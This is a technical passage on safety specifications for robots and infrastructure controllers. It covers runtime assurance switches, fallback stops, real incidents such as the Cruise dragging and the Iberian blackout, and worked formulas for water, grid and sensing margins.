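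Few tests have used physical robots. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, had a machine learn a penalty for side effects by asking people for feedback, and evaluated it in simulation. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, used two small wheeled TurtleBots making deliveries in a room. The paper examines side effects that robots cause only together. For example, several robots carrying large shelves can block a narrow corridor that one robot would leave passable.

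A central program calculates the joint penalty and divides it among the robots according to how much each could have reduced it. The robots then plan again, but their tasks still take priority over avoiding side effects, whereas dont-disturb ranks protection above the user's orders. The share of states with side effects fell from 40.3% to 10.3%, and the room's layout made some side effects unavoidable. Another method produced a share of 46.8%, worse than using no penalty, because each robot's part of the joint penalty was too small to make it avoid side effects.

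The result shows that real robots can plan around a given penalty. It does not test relative reachability or attainable utility preservation, because the central program already had a model of the side effects and their penalties. Rustagi and Saisubramanian assume that a designer supplies this model or that the system learns it from human feedback, so somebody still has to recognise the blocked corridor as a problem.

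## What the machine does when the rule is about to be broken

A machine's *fallback action* is what it does when no check can any longer show that its planned action obeys the specification. For most robots, this means stopping. Engineers usually build the fallback into an arrangement called *runtime assurance*. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a common form, the *Simplex architecture*. A primary controller, which doesn't need to be verified, does the job, and a simple backup controller carries out the fallback. A monitor looks for approaching violations, and a switch determines which controller's commands reach the motors.

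In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness during a tight turn over Arizona. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A runtime assurance system called Auto GCAS predicted a collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare. The student was the primary controller, and the fallback was a single manoeuvre.

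A safety filter adjusts the proposed command, whereas Simplex replaces it. The advantage of Simplex is that engineers have to verify only the fallback, the monitor and the switch, which are simple. A hospital could give its robot a new route planner every month without repeating the safety proof, as long as those three parts stay the same.

### When to switch

Like a safety filter, the switch has to act before a violation becomes unavoidable, which here means while the fallback can still succeed. It uses the fallback's own safe set, the set R of *recoverable* states. If the machine is in state x and the primary controller proposes command u, the next state is f(x, u, w), where w stands for anything outside the machine's control, such as a visitor's next step. The switch lets the command through only if

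f(x, u, w) ∈ R for every w that the world model permits.

The switch accepts a command from the primary controller only if the command leads to a state in R. Otherwise it applies the fallback, which keeps the machine in R. R is therefore invariant, meaning that a machine that starts in R never leaves it, whatever the primary controller proposes.

Suppose the hospital robot drives towards a parcel at 1 metre per second and makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. Its planner commands an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, and its fallback is to brake at 2 metres per second squared. The table compares three switching rules.

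| The switch applies the brakes if | Distance to the parcel at which this happens (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The next state would break the rule | 0.11 or less | The robot hits the parcel, because it needs 0.25 m to stop |
| The next state would not be recoverable | 0.41 or less | The robot stops in time |
| The current state is within a fixed margin of the edge of R | 0.55 or less | The robot stops in time but also brakes when it could safely have continued |

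Mitsch and colleagues require the same 0.41 metres for static safety, since their formula is this switching rule for a robot that falls back on braking. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the fixed margin as a common technique. The margin depends on how fast the state can change and how long the machine waits between decisions, and it is 0.30 metres for a robot with a top speed of 2.0 metres per second. With a fixed margin, the switch doesn't have to examine the command, but the robot brakes earlier than necessary.

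For many machines, nobody can write down R as a formula. The switch can instead simulate the fallback from the next state, as Yüksel and Aksaray do with their backup policy. The simulation can end once the machine reaches a state already known to be safe, such as standing still. Hobbs and colleagues note that simulation handles changing surroundings better, but that its predictions become less accurate as the simulated recovery gets longer.

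In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) leave even the backup controller unverified. At each step, the backup controller proposes a sequence of commands that begins with the primary controller's command. The switch accepts the sequence only if it is *permanently safe*, which means that every later state is allowed, even if the machine repeats the last command for ever. If the check fails or takes too long, the machine follows the last sequence that passed. The safety proof requires a safe sequence at the start, a correct switch and an accurate world model. In a scenario with 15 F-16s crossing a circle, two aircraft collided when neural networks acted alone, but with the switch all the aircraft stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

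### Giving control back

The switch also needs a rule for returning control. If it returns control as soon as the robot is back inside R, the robot may stop and start many times a minute at the edge. Auto GCAS avoids this by holding its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a course clear of the ground. Another remedy is a *dwell time*, a minimum period for which the backup must stay in control. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains that switching too quickly between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each is stable on its own.

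Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues tested a switch on a path-following wheeled robot (*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, 2026). Their design can choose among several verified backups, so it can leave the primary controller in charge in more situations. The switch took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time between commands. It kept the robot within its limits when the researchers injected faults and when a neural network trained by imitation drove it. The limits concerned how far the robot strayed from its path, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would protect people crossing that path.

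*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the whole guarantee depends on the backup and the switch running correctly. Agility Robotics, an American company that makes a two-legged warehouse robot called Digit, learned this from an early model. The company's *Built for the Real World* describes adding a safety controller separate from the robot. When communication between the two failed, the robot fell over.

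### Robots that need power to stand

An emergency stop that cuts a robot's power at once can cause the contact it is meant to prevent. A wheeled robot usually stays where it is when its power is cut, but a two-legged robot topples. A rigid pole 1.75 metres tall can hit anyone within 1.75 metres as it falls, and its top reaches the floor at about 7 metres per second.

Agility moved the safety computer on board and added a *category 1 stop*, which brings the robot to a controlled halt before cutting the power. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling. This is a better fallback, but a fault in the battery, the motors or the balancing software can prevent the controlled stop. The company considered these measures insufficient for work among people and kept its robots behind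 barriers.

The fifth-generation Digit, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, is designed to work without barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that it detects people nearby and stops or sits down if needed to avoid a collision. It also gives visible and audible signals before it moves. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, quotes the company describing the robot's options as "avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". In Agility's promotional video, the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

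Sitting makes sense as a fallback because a robot close to the floor has less far to fall. But the robot is moving while it sits down, and it needs free floor. If sitting takes 1.5 seconds (an invented figure), a visitor walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 2.4 metres in that time. The robot would have to start sitting before the visitor came that close, which may be impossible at a blind corner. An auditor should ask for the measured sitting time and what the robot does if a parcel or somebody's foot is where its knees will land. Claims Journal describes legged humanoids as less predictable than similar wheeled machines and a bigger safety risk near people.

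No published ISO standard covers this hazard. According to a notice from the British trade association MTA, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing robots, the industrial robot standard leaves out the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 does not address industrial workplaces. The draft scope of a proposed standard, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers legged or wheeled robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It includes all significant hazards during intended use and foreseeable misuse.

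In June 2026 the draft was at stage 30.20, the start of consultation on a committee draft, with more drafts and votes to come. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would not cover a two-legged robot in a hospital's public corridor. A second part will cover how installers put such robots to use. Agility Robotics is among the companies writing the standard, which is normal in standards work, but buyers should know this before treating compliance as an outside judgement of the robot.

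### Two failures on the road

A car doesn't fall over when it stops, but stopping it can still go wrong. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a safe command sequence for a driverless car could steer it to the side of the road and stop it. A Cruise car did roughly this in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, with terrible results.

A human driver had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the Cruise car's path. The car braked, hit her and stopped. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' order suspending Cruise's permits, the car then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath it. It travelled about 20 feet and reached 7 miles per hour before stopping again. Cruise explained in its recall notice that the software had classified the impact as coming from the side, so it commanded the car to leave the traffic lane instead of staying where it was.

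The car followed its rule for the kind of collision it had registered and moved to get out of the way of traffic. The rule didn't forbid moving while someone might be underneath. Better detection would have helped, but the rule would still fail whenever the car misclassified a collision. A more cautious rule would keep the car still after any contact until a person had confirmed that nobody was trapped. Hobbs and colleagues describe a suitable component, an *interlock monitor*, which blocks a fallback when it would be dangerous, for example when a robot is physically attached to another machine.

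The second failure involved cars that stayed still. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and driverless Waymo taxis stopped at junctions and held up traffic. Waymo said that its cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that they may go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dead signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at about the same time that some waited too long for an answer.

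Each waiting car obeyed the rule to stop at a dead signal and, when in doubt, wait for confirmation. The rule set no limit on how long a car could wait in a junction or on how many could wait at once. Suppose ten remote workers each need 30 seconds per request. They can answer 20 requests a minute, so if 100 cars send requests at once, the last one waits five minutes. Testing one car at one dead signal would not reveal this delay.

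### What a fallback has to specify

Neither passive safety nor passive friendly safety prohibits a car from standing still in a junction or a delivery robot from standing still on a curb cut. Mehmood and colleagues' proof has the same gap, because a stop is permanently safe only if the specification counts standing still as safe. The fallback therefore needs its own rule against interference, covering where the machine may stop, how long it may stay there, and who removes it.

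Let *halted* mean that the fallback has stopped the robot, *acceptable* that its position leaves 1.2 metres of clear width and blocks no curb cut, fire door or junction, and *gone* that it has left that position. With times in minutes, the first two requirements become

G (halted → acceptable) and G (halted → F[0,10] gone).

A monitor can check both. The deadline also applies to a robot that a safety filter has left stuck in front of an obstacle.

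The rule about where a robot may stop changes the switching condition. If a robot may not halt on a road, braking there is no longer a valid fallback, and states on the road are recoverable only if the robot can get off it. The switch has to check this before the robot leaves the pavement, much as drivers wait to enter a junction until their exit is clear. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second takes eight seconds to cross a 12-metre road, so the switch has to predict other people's behaviour over eight seconds instead of the half second needed for braking. No model of pedestrians can guarantee that the far curb cut will still be free by then, so the specification should also name a next-best place to stop and the conditions under which the robot may use it.

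A fault may have caused the stop, so the robot may be unable to meet the ten-minute deadline alone. A nurse cannot push a 300-kilogram robot with locked wheels, so somebody on duty has to be able to reach it, release its brakes and move it. The hospital also has to plan for a network failure that stops every robot at once. A porter who needs five minutes per robot can move only two before the deadline.

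### When two rules conflict

Sometimes no action obeys every rule. Suppose the robot is moving at 1 metre per second and a porter is pushing a bed 0.80 metres behind it at the same speed. A visitor steps out and stands still 0.30 metres ahead of the robot. The porter takes 0.7 seconds to react and then slows at 1 metre per second squared, so the bed needs 1.20 metres to stop. The robot must travel at least 0.40 metres before stopping to avoid the bed, but it must stop within 0.30 metres to avoid the visitor.

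Engineers can deal with such conflicts by ranking the rules. The robot keeps only the possible actions that break the highest rule least, then narrows those to the ones that break the next rule least, and so on. For example, the hospital might rank "do not drive into anyone" above "do not make others run into you".

| Robot's braking (m/s²) | Stops after (m) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 (its maximum) | 0.25 | The bed hits the robot at 0.55 m/s |
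| 1.67 | 0.30 | The bed hits the robot at 0.45 m/s |
| 1.25 | 0.40 | The robot hits the visitor at 0.50 m/s |

The ranking selects the middle row. A robot that always brakes as hard as it can would also spare the visitor, but the bed would hit the robot harder.

Aircraft designers face the same choice. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular system that has a separate backup for each danger and deals with the most critical one first, as a human pilot would. The modular system is easier to verify, but it may avoid the ground by flying into a forbidden zone, even when another manoeuvre would have avoided both. An integrated system looks for such a manoeuvre, but it costs much more and takes longer to develop.

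A ranking can't settle which collision to avoid when both people have the same claim. If the rule were "nobody gets hurt", the robot would need to compare the two collisions, for example by the predicted force on each person. Passive safety forbids only collisions in which the robot is moving, so it always favours the visitor over the patient in the bed, although this preference is never stated in the rule. A hospital might accept that preference, but it should do so knowingly.

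The requirements for Auto GCAS are also in order of priority. The first is to do no harm, the second is not to interfere, and the last is to prevent collisions, which is the system's main purpose. "Do no harm" means, among other things, that the system must not act when a component it relies on has failed. "Do not interfere" includes staying inactive during landings and letting the pilot turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot thought that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off and lose its protection.

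To find out when a recovery counts as unnecessary, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, they set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the system could still prevent a crash. Pilots do not regard a recovery as a nuisance if it starts later than that limit.

Lift doors should reopen when in doubt, because failing to detect a person in the doorway is much worse than reopening for no reason. A hospital robot may need to stop readily in some places and less readily in others. An unnecessary stop in a wide, empty corridor delays it by a few seconds, but one in front of a fire door during an evacuation could lead to deaths.

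## Rules for controllers of power, water and buildings

Unlike most robots, a controller that supplies a service cannot simply stop. In the water district, every pump command changes the pressure at every tap, so a dont-disturb rule for pressure, like strict noninterference, would forbid the controller from doing its job. An impact measure with an inaction baseline is too lenient, because the district would have no water without the controller, and even very poor service would count as an improvement. The specification therefore has to bound the effect on each customer.

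### A specification for the water district

Let pᵢ be the pressure at customer i in bar, and cᵢ the chlorine concentration there in milligrams per litre. Let uⱼ be the set point of device j, the speed or position the controller orders a pump or valve to hold, as a percentage of its range. An operator who takes over device j enters a value oⱼ. The limits in the table are invented. A real utility would take them from its licence and drinking-water law.

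| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| Enough pressure, but not enough to burst pipes | G (mᵢ ≤ pᵢ ≤ 6), with mᵢ = 1.5 for households and 2.0 for the clinic |
| Clean water | G (0.2 ≤ cᵢ ≤ 1.0) |
| Gradual changes | G (uⱼ has changed by at most 5 points in the past minute) |
| No cut without authorisation | G (cutᵢ → authorisedᵢ) |
| Manual override | G (manualⱼ → uⱼ = oⱼ) |

The pressure rule applies at each customer, but the district has one sensor per zone. Pressure falls by about 1 bar for every 10 metres of height. If the sensor reads 2.5 bar, a house 12 metres higher gets about 1.3 bar, which is below the minimum.

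The pressure rule will also fail when a fire crew opens a hydrant, unless the utility writes an exception such as

G (¬fire → pᵢ ≥ 1.5) and G (fire → pᵢ ≥ 0.7).

The lower limit should stay well above zero, because dirty groundwater can seep into a leaky pipe that has lost its pressure.

Sudden changes are dangerous because moving water has momentum. A valve that stops the flow abruptly raises the pressure by ρaΔv, where ρ is the density of water, a the speed of a pressure wave in the pipe and Δv the change in the water's speed. With a = 1,000 metres per second, stopping water that flows at 0.5 metres per second adds 5 bar. The full surge occurs if the valve closes before the wave has travelled to the far end of the pipe and back, which takes two seconds in a one-kilometre pipe. A pressure log with one entry per minute would probably not record the surge. The rule about gradual changes limits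 the controller's commands, so an auditor can check it from the command log without a model of the pipes. However, closing a fully open valve at 5 points a minute takes 20 minutes, which is far too slow for a burst main, so the utility needs a separate emergency procedure.

The rule against cuts works better if *cut* means a command from the controller that, according to the world model, will leave the zone without supply. If it meant only closing the valve into the zone, the controller could cut off the zone by stopping the pump behind the valve. A definition based on loss of pressure would make a burst main a violation even when the controller had issued no command. The authorisation for a cut should record who gave it, which zone it covers and when it expires, as with consent to move the parcel.

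A controller can obey the override formula and still defeat the override. Suppose an operator opens a valve by hand to flush a dirty main. The pressure drops, and the controller throttles another valve upstream, which stops the flushing. To prevent this, the specification could forbid the controller from adjusting the other devices that feed the zone until the operator ends the override, unless another customer's minimum is at risk. It should also forbid the controller from ending the override.

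### Voltage and frequency

On an electricity grid, the corresponding quantities are voltage, which varies from place to place, and frequency, which is almost the same across a connected grid. For lines with a nominal voltage of 400 kilovolts (kV), Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the harmonised European range as 380 to 420 kV. With vₖ for the voltage at point k and f for the frequency, whose nominal value in Europe is 50 hertz, the rules are

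G (380 ≤ vₖ ≤ 420) and G (|f − 50| ≤ δ).

Operators take δ from the European guideline on transmission system operation. Frequency falls when customers use more power than the generators supply, so a grid controller can break the rule by doing nothing, just as a water controller can.

### Layers that already exist

Infrastructure engineers don't rely on the controller alone to keep such limits. They add layers of protection that work even if the controller fails.

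| Layer | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | Restrict the set points and raise an alarm near the edge | The pump's speed may not exceed 90% |
| Interlock | Blocks a command unless a condition holds | The pump cannot start while its inlet valve is closed |
| Safety instrumented system | Brings the process to a predefined safe state, using its own sensors, logic and actuators | A separate level switch stops the pumps before the tank overflows |
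| Protective relay | Measures current, voltage or frequency and opens a circuit breaker | A relay disconnects a transformer when the voltage is too high |

Separate sensors prevent a single sensor fault from defeating both the controller and the safety system. Suppose the controller would overfill the tank once in ten years, and the safety system fails one time in a hundred when needed. If the failures are independent, the tank overflows once in 1,000 years. But if both systems use the same level sensor, and that sensor causes a dangerous fault once in 50 years, the tank overflows about once in 50 years.

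A learned controller normally sits above these layers and proposes set points. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) describes one in an Indiana house that adjusted only the thermostat, while the manufacturer's software ran the heat pump's compressor and fan. A safety filter or a runtime assurance switch can go between the learned controller and the layers below it.

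*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) describes a similar division. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this guidance with eight other agencies, representing seven countries in all. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance uses the Purdue Model, which numbers a plant's systems from sensors and actuators at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, on tasks such as spotting faults or balancing loads, and large language models typically work at levels 4 and 5.

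The protective layers usually protect equipment by switching it off. That is safe for the tank or transformer but not for the customers who depend on it, and no single relay can adjust for the actions of all the others.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed and more than 50 million people lost power. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, describes the event as Europe's first blackout from overvoltage and attributes it to a combination of factors. The panel's list of causes includes no AI controller.

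Many generators help hold the voltage down by absorbing *reactive power*, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. When one of these generators disconnects, the voltage rises.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Overvoltage protection disconnects a transformer near Granada that is delivering 355 megawatts |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 megawatts |
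| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces start to disconnect, removing 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the grid collapses |

According to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, the 400 kV side of the Granada transformer was at 417.9 kV, within the European range, when the transformer tripped. Its protection had reacted to the voltage on the other side. In its October 2025 factual report, the panel could not establish why most of the plants in the 12:33:17 event disconnected.

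An overvoltage relay disconnects its plant when the local voltage reaches a set threshold. Suppose five plants have thresholds of 418, 423, 428, 433 and 438 kV, and each disconnection raises the voltage by 6 kV (invented numbers). When the voltage reaches 418 kV, the first plant disconnects and the voltage rises to 424 kV. That disconnects the second plant, and the process continues until all five are disconnected. An auditor who checked each relay against its own rule would find no violation. To find the problem, the auditor needs a world model that includes all five plants and how each disconnection affects the voltage.

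In Spain, some local rules were also wrong. Power Magazine reports that some plants had thresholds below the applicable limits, and some disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Even correct settings left little room, because Spanish rules allowed up to 435 kV in transient conditions but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. An allowed voltage could therefore be unsafe, just as a robot can be within its speed limit but moving too fast to brake in time.

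Automatic schemes then disconnected customers, as designed. Engineers had built these schemes mainly for generation shortages, in which the frequency falls. Disconnecting customers could not correct overvoltage, because lightly loaded lines push the voltage up.

Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator and thus an interested party, concluded that events had far exceeded the N-1 criterion, which requires a grid to survive the loss of any one component. This may well be true, but the criterion is only useful if the other components stay connected while the voltage is within limits, and they may not if their disconnection thresholds are set too low.

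The official scale for classifying grid incidents also shows how a time limit can hide a violation. It counts high voltage only if it lasts for more than 30 seconds. With v as a multiple of the nominal voltage and time in seconds, this amounts to the rule

G F[0,30] (v ≤ 1.1).

According to an extract from the final report in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), the voltage in Spain was above 1.1 for 16 seconds. The grid then collapsed and the voltage fell, so Spain recorded no high-voltage violation, although the scale has a separate category for blackouts. A utility that used the formula as a control rule would need to add a minimum voltage.

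### Learned controllers in practice

Most learned controllers for infrastructure have run only in simulation. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an earlier survey in which 11% of studies of reinforcement learning for building control had applied it in a real building. Buildings are a sensible place to start using these controllers outside simulation, since an underheated room does less harm than a power outage.

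The controller that Mulayim and colleagues tested live for a month in winter had no hard temperature limit in its objective, only a penalty for straying from the occupants' preferred temperature. It saved 20.9% of the heat pump's energy compared with ordinary thermostat control (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 38.3%), but it kept the house at an average of 18.3°C instead of 19.9°C. After correcting for the lower temperature, they put the saving at 8.0%, so much of the original figure apparently came from keeping the occupants colder. A standard formula predicted that on average 13.5% of people would be dissatisfied with the temperature, compared with 7.3% under ordinary control and the 10% practitioners usually accept.

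The occupants reported discomfort three times. Two of those times, the house was at exactly 18°C, the temperature they had requested for that hour, so a monitor comparing the temperature with their stated preference would have detected no violation. By the end of the month, the controller's model of the house also wrongly implied that sunshine cooled the rooms.

In another live test, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) put a controller trained in simulation into a home without further training. The controller kept the rooms within their comfort ranges, except for brief peaks of less than 1°C above the upper limit in one zone. The simulation had not accurately reproduced heat from the sun.

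Evidence for grids comes largely from simulations. *PowerZooJax* (2026) tested controllers on a simulated grid, where almost none of them broke the normal voltage limits. It then narrowed the limits without changing the controllers' decisions. In a 48-step episode, the voltage was outside the narrower limits for 8.73 steps with no control, 5.97 with a conventional rule and 4.91 (about 10% of steps) with the best learned controllers. A learned controller trained with an explicit constraint did worse, at 7.94 steps. The controllers were not aiming for the narrower limits, so these figures measure how much margin they happened to leave rather than how well they obey a limit.

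Many grid controllers learn voltage limits through a fixed penalty for violations. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) explains that the penalty's weight is hard to choose, a problem impact measures share. It adds that a controller that learns by trial and error can also violate the limits during training, so making the final controller safe is not enough.

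Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures*, used a stronger constraint for the pumps that fill rooftop water tanks. They measure risk by how far the tank is from half full and how much power the pumps draw. Let Rₕ be the learned controller's total risk up to hour h, and Sₕ the total that a simple, trusted controller would have incurred. The learned controller must satisfy

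Rₕ ≤ (1 + λ)Sₕ

at every hour and for every pattern of demand. In simulations of 20 buildings, based on recorded water use, Yang and colleagues compared this constraint with one that holds only on average. The risk ratio in the table compares each controller's total risk with a reference, and the figures are the worst cases.

| Controller | Average energy cost (US$) | Highest risk ratio | Highest risk ratio with noisier demand |
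|---|---|---|---|
| Simple controller | 7,344 | 2.04 | 4.09 |
| Learned, no safety constraint | 6,169 | 6.17 | 11.00 |
| Learned, constraint on average risk | 6,584 | 4.60 | 7.68 |
| Learned, constraint at every hour, λ = 0.4 | 6,872 | 2.76 | 4.36 |

Under the average constraint, the learned controller's expected risk could be no higher than the simple controller's, but its worst case was more than twice as bad. Under the hourly constraint, its worst case was at most 1.4 times the simple controller's, and it still saved about 6% of the energy cost.

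But the hourly constraint limits a running total of risk, not the water level. Suppose a tank holds 80 cubic metres and risk is the squared distance from 40. If by noon the simple controller has accumulated 1,000 and the learned one only 100, the constraint would let the learned controller add 1,300 in the next hour, enough to leave 4 cubic metres in the tank. Yang and colleagues' algorithm holds part of the allowance in reserve, so it may not drain the tank that far. If a building depends on the tank for fighting fires, its controller should still have a separate rule setting a minimum level.

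Engineers can enforce such a minimum without machine learning. In *A Robust Predictive Control Method for Pump Scheduling in Water Distribution Networks*, Ürkmez, Kallesøe and colleagues (2025) put bounds on the errors in the model and the demand forecast, then planned the pumping to keep the tanks within their limits despite those errors. On a model of the network in Randers, Denmark, the method met its constraints better than the other predictive controllers they tried.

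### When a person has to approve

CISA and its partners warn in their guidance that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They recommend limiting active control by AI without a person in the loop, and reverting to conventional automation or manual control when the AI's performance falls below set thresholds. Logs should identify the AI separately from human users and other machines, so that an auditor could establish who or what closed a valve.

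The guidance is voluntary and leaves the thresholds to the operators. For the water district, one of them could be

G (low → F[0,1] conventional),

where *low* means that some customer's pressure is within 0.3 bar of its minimum, *conventional* means that the old controller is in charge, and time is in minutes.

Human approval suits a pump schedule that takes effect over an hour. It would have been too slow in Spain, where 27 seconds passed between the trip at Granada and the final separation from France. Spanish operators still had spare shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, but had to connect them by hand and ran out of time. The expert panel wants this switching automated. Decisions that must take effect within seconds should therefore be left to simple automatic systems that engineers have already verified, and people can approve the settings of those systems in advance.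 CISA also warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skill to run the plant manually, in which case a right to override the controller would be of little use.

### Who gets the lowest pressure

A controller can meet a limit on average while the same people always receive the worst service. *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a set of simulated tests for learned controllers, scores its water task partly on the share of total demand that the network meets. That share can hide shortages for customers with low pressure. *WaterAdmin* (2026), which tests AI agents on a simulated network, assumes that customers get all the water they want at 60 pounds per square inch (about 4.1 bar) or more. Below that, they get a fraction √(p/4.1) of what they want, where p is the pressure in bar.

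Suppose ten zones have equal demand for water. If nine have full pressure and the zone on the hill has 1.0 bar, the hill zone gets half of its demand and the network meets 95% of total demand. If all ten have 3.7 bar, every zone gets 95% of its demand. The score is the same, but pumping water up the hill uses energy, so having the controller also minimise cost favours leaving the hill zone short.

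A minimum for each customer removes the worst cases, but people at the household minimum of 1.5 bar would still get only about 60% of the water they want, possibly for years. In other services, too, the losses can keep falling on the same people. In the home with the heat pump, all the comfort violations fell on whoever used the bathroom and dressing area. *Learning to Pursue AC Optimal Power Flow Solutions with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) simulates a grid where, without voltage control, protection disconnects solar plants when the voltage gets too high. Voltage tends to rise most at the far end of a line, so the same owners would lose output on every sunny day.

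A specification can limit each zone's share of the shortage over time. Suppose a water district with ten zones has to reduce the pressure in one of them for two hours a day over 30 days. If it always chooses the zone on the hill, that zone has 60 hours of low pressure. If it rotates, each zone has six. In both cases the network violates its pressure target for 60 of 7,200 zone-hours, or 0.8%, so a limit on the overall violation rate cannot distinguish them. A rule that no zone may have more than ten hours of low pressure in any 30 days would allow the rotation and forbid always choosing the hill, and a monitor can check it from the pressure log.

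Equal hours may not be fair either, since two hours without enough water matter more to a dialysis clinic than to a car wash. If the district exempts the clinic's zone, each of the other nine zones must accept 6.7 hours instead of six. The people in those zones have more right to a say in that choice than the company that trains the controller.

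## Turning sensor data and general rules into a concrete formula

In *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* (2009), a post on the website of the rescue robotics centre CRASAR, the roboticist Robin Murphy recalls a researcher telling the press that a robot met Asimov's First Law because it could avoid people. The robot actually avoided heat sources, and people are warm. Such a robot would also avoid a radiator, and it might drive into a visitor whose thick coat kept the heat in.

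A water controller can read pressure from a gauge, but no instrument directly measures the predicate "person", so a robot has to infer it from images, distances or heat. Formal methods represent this step with a *labelling function*, which, as Manganaris and colleagues explain, maps each state to the set of predicates that are true in it. Proofs take this function as given, but on a real robot a detector supplies the labels and sometimes gets them wrong.

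Let *near* be true when a person is within one metre, and *seen* when the detector reports one there. The hospital wants G (near → slow), but the monitor can only check G (seen → slow). The second rule guarantees the first only if the detector never misses anyone who is near. False alarms slow the robot unnecessarily but cannot make it break this rule. For a rule that grants permission, such as G (push → released), the dangerous error is a false detection. If the robot wrongly concludes that the owner has released a parcel, it may push the parcel, whereas missing a real release only delays the robot. Overall accuracy combines the two kinds of error, so an auditor should ask for each rate separately.

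### Missing the same person five times

The distance sensor on Bohrer and colleagues' small robot detected obstacles only about 94% of the time. Suppose the hospital robot's person detector also misses 6% of the people in its images and processes ten images a second. If misses were independent, the chance of missing someone in five successive images, or half a second, would be 0.06⁵, about one in 1.3 million.

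But successive images are nearly identical, so whatever hid the visitor in one image, such as a dark coat against a dark wall, probably hides him in the next. If a miss is followed by another miss 90% of the time, the chance of five misses in a row is 0.06 × 0.9⁴, or about 4%. If we don't know how the errors are related, the only safe upper bound is the miss rate for a single image, 6%.

A robot moving at a constant 1 metre per second needs 1.31 metres of clearance to satisfy passive safety if a visitor is walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second. If the detector loses the visitor at that distance for half a second, the gap closes by 1.30 metres, leaving one centimetre when the robot detects him again. The theorem is still correct, but its assumption that the robot knows where the visitor is no longer holds. With 200 such encounters a day and a 4% chance of losing the visitor at the critical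 moment, the theorem would fail to cover about eight encounters a day.

The simplest remedy is a worst-case margin. If engineers can establish that the detector never loses a person for more than half a second, they can add 1.30 metres to the required distance, which makes it 2.61 metres. This limit is hard to establish because the robot's log has no entry for a person it missed. Somebody has to compare the log with an independent record, such as video from a ceiling camera. If a visitor first appears in the log one metre from the robot, the detector probably missed him earlier.

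### Margins from past errors

*Conformal prediction* calculates a margin from past errors instead of assuming a worst case. Suppose the hospital records 199 encounters with a more accurate set of sensors and notes the largest error in the robot's distance measurement during each one. It sorts the 199 errors from smallest to largest and uses the 198th as the margin. With n past encounters and a permitted failure rate α, the margin is the error at position

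(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

Here α is 1%, so the position is 200 × 0.99 = 198. The next encounter's error is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking, and only two of them are above the margin. So if the margin is 0.18 metres, a monitor that requires a measured distance of at least 1.18 metres keeps the true distance at 1.0 metre or more in at least 99% of encounters.

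This calculation needs no assumption about how errors in successive images are related, since each encounter contributes a single number. A margin based on individual images would be much weaker, because the 1% of images in which it fails could all be of the same person.

A person whom the detector misses completely counts as an infinite error. If the detector misses two of the 199 people, the 198th error is infinite, so no margin can achieve 99% and the hospital needs a better detector.

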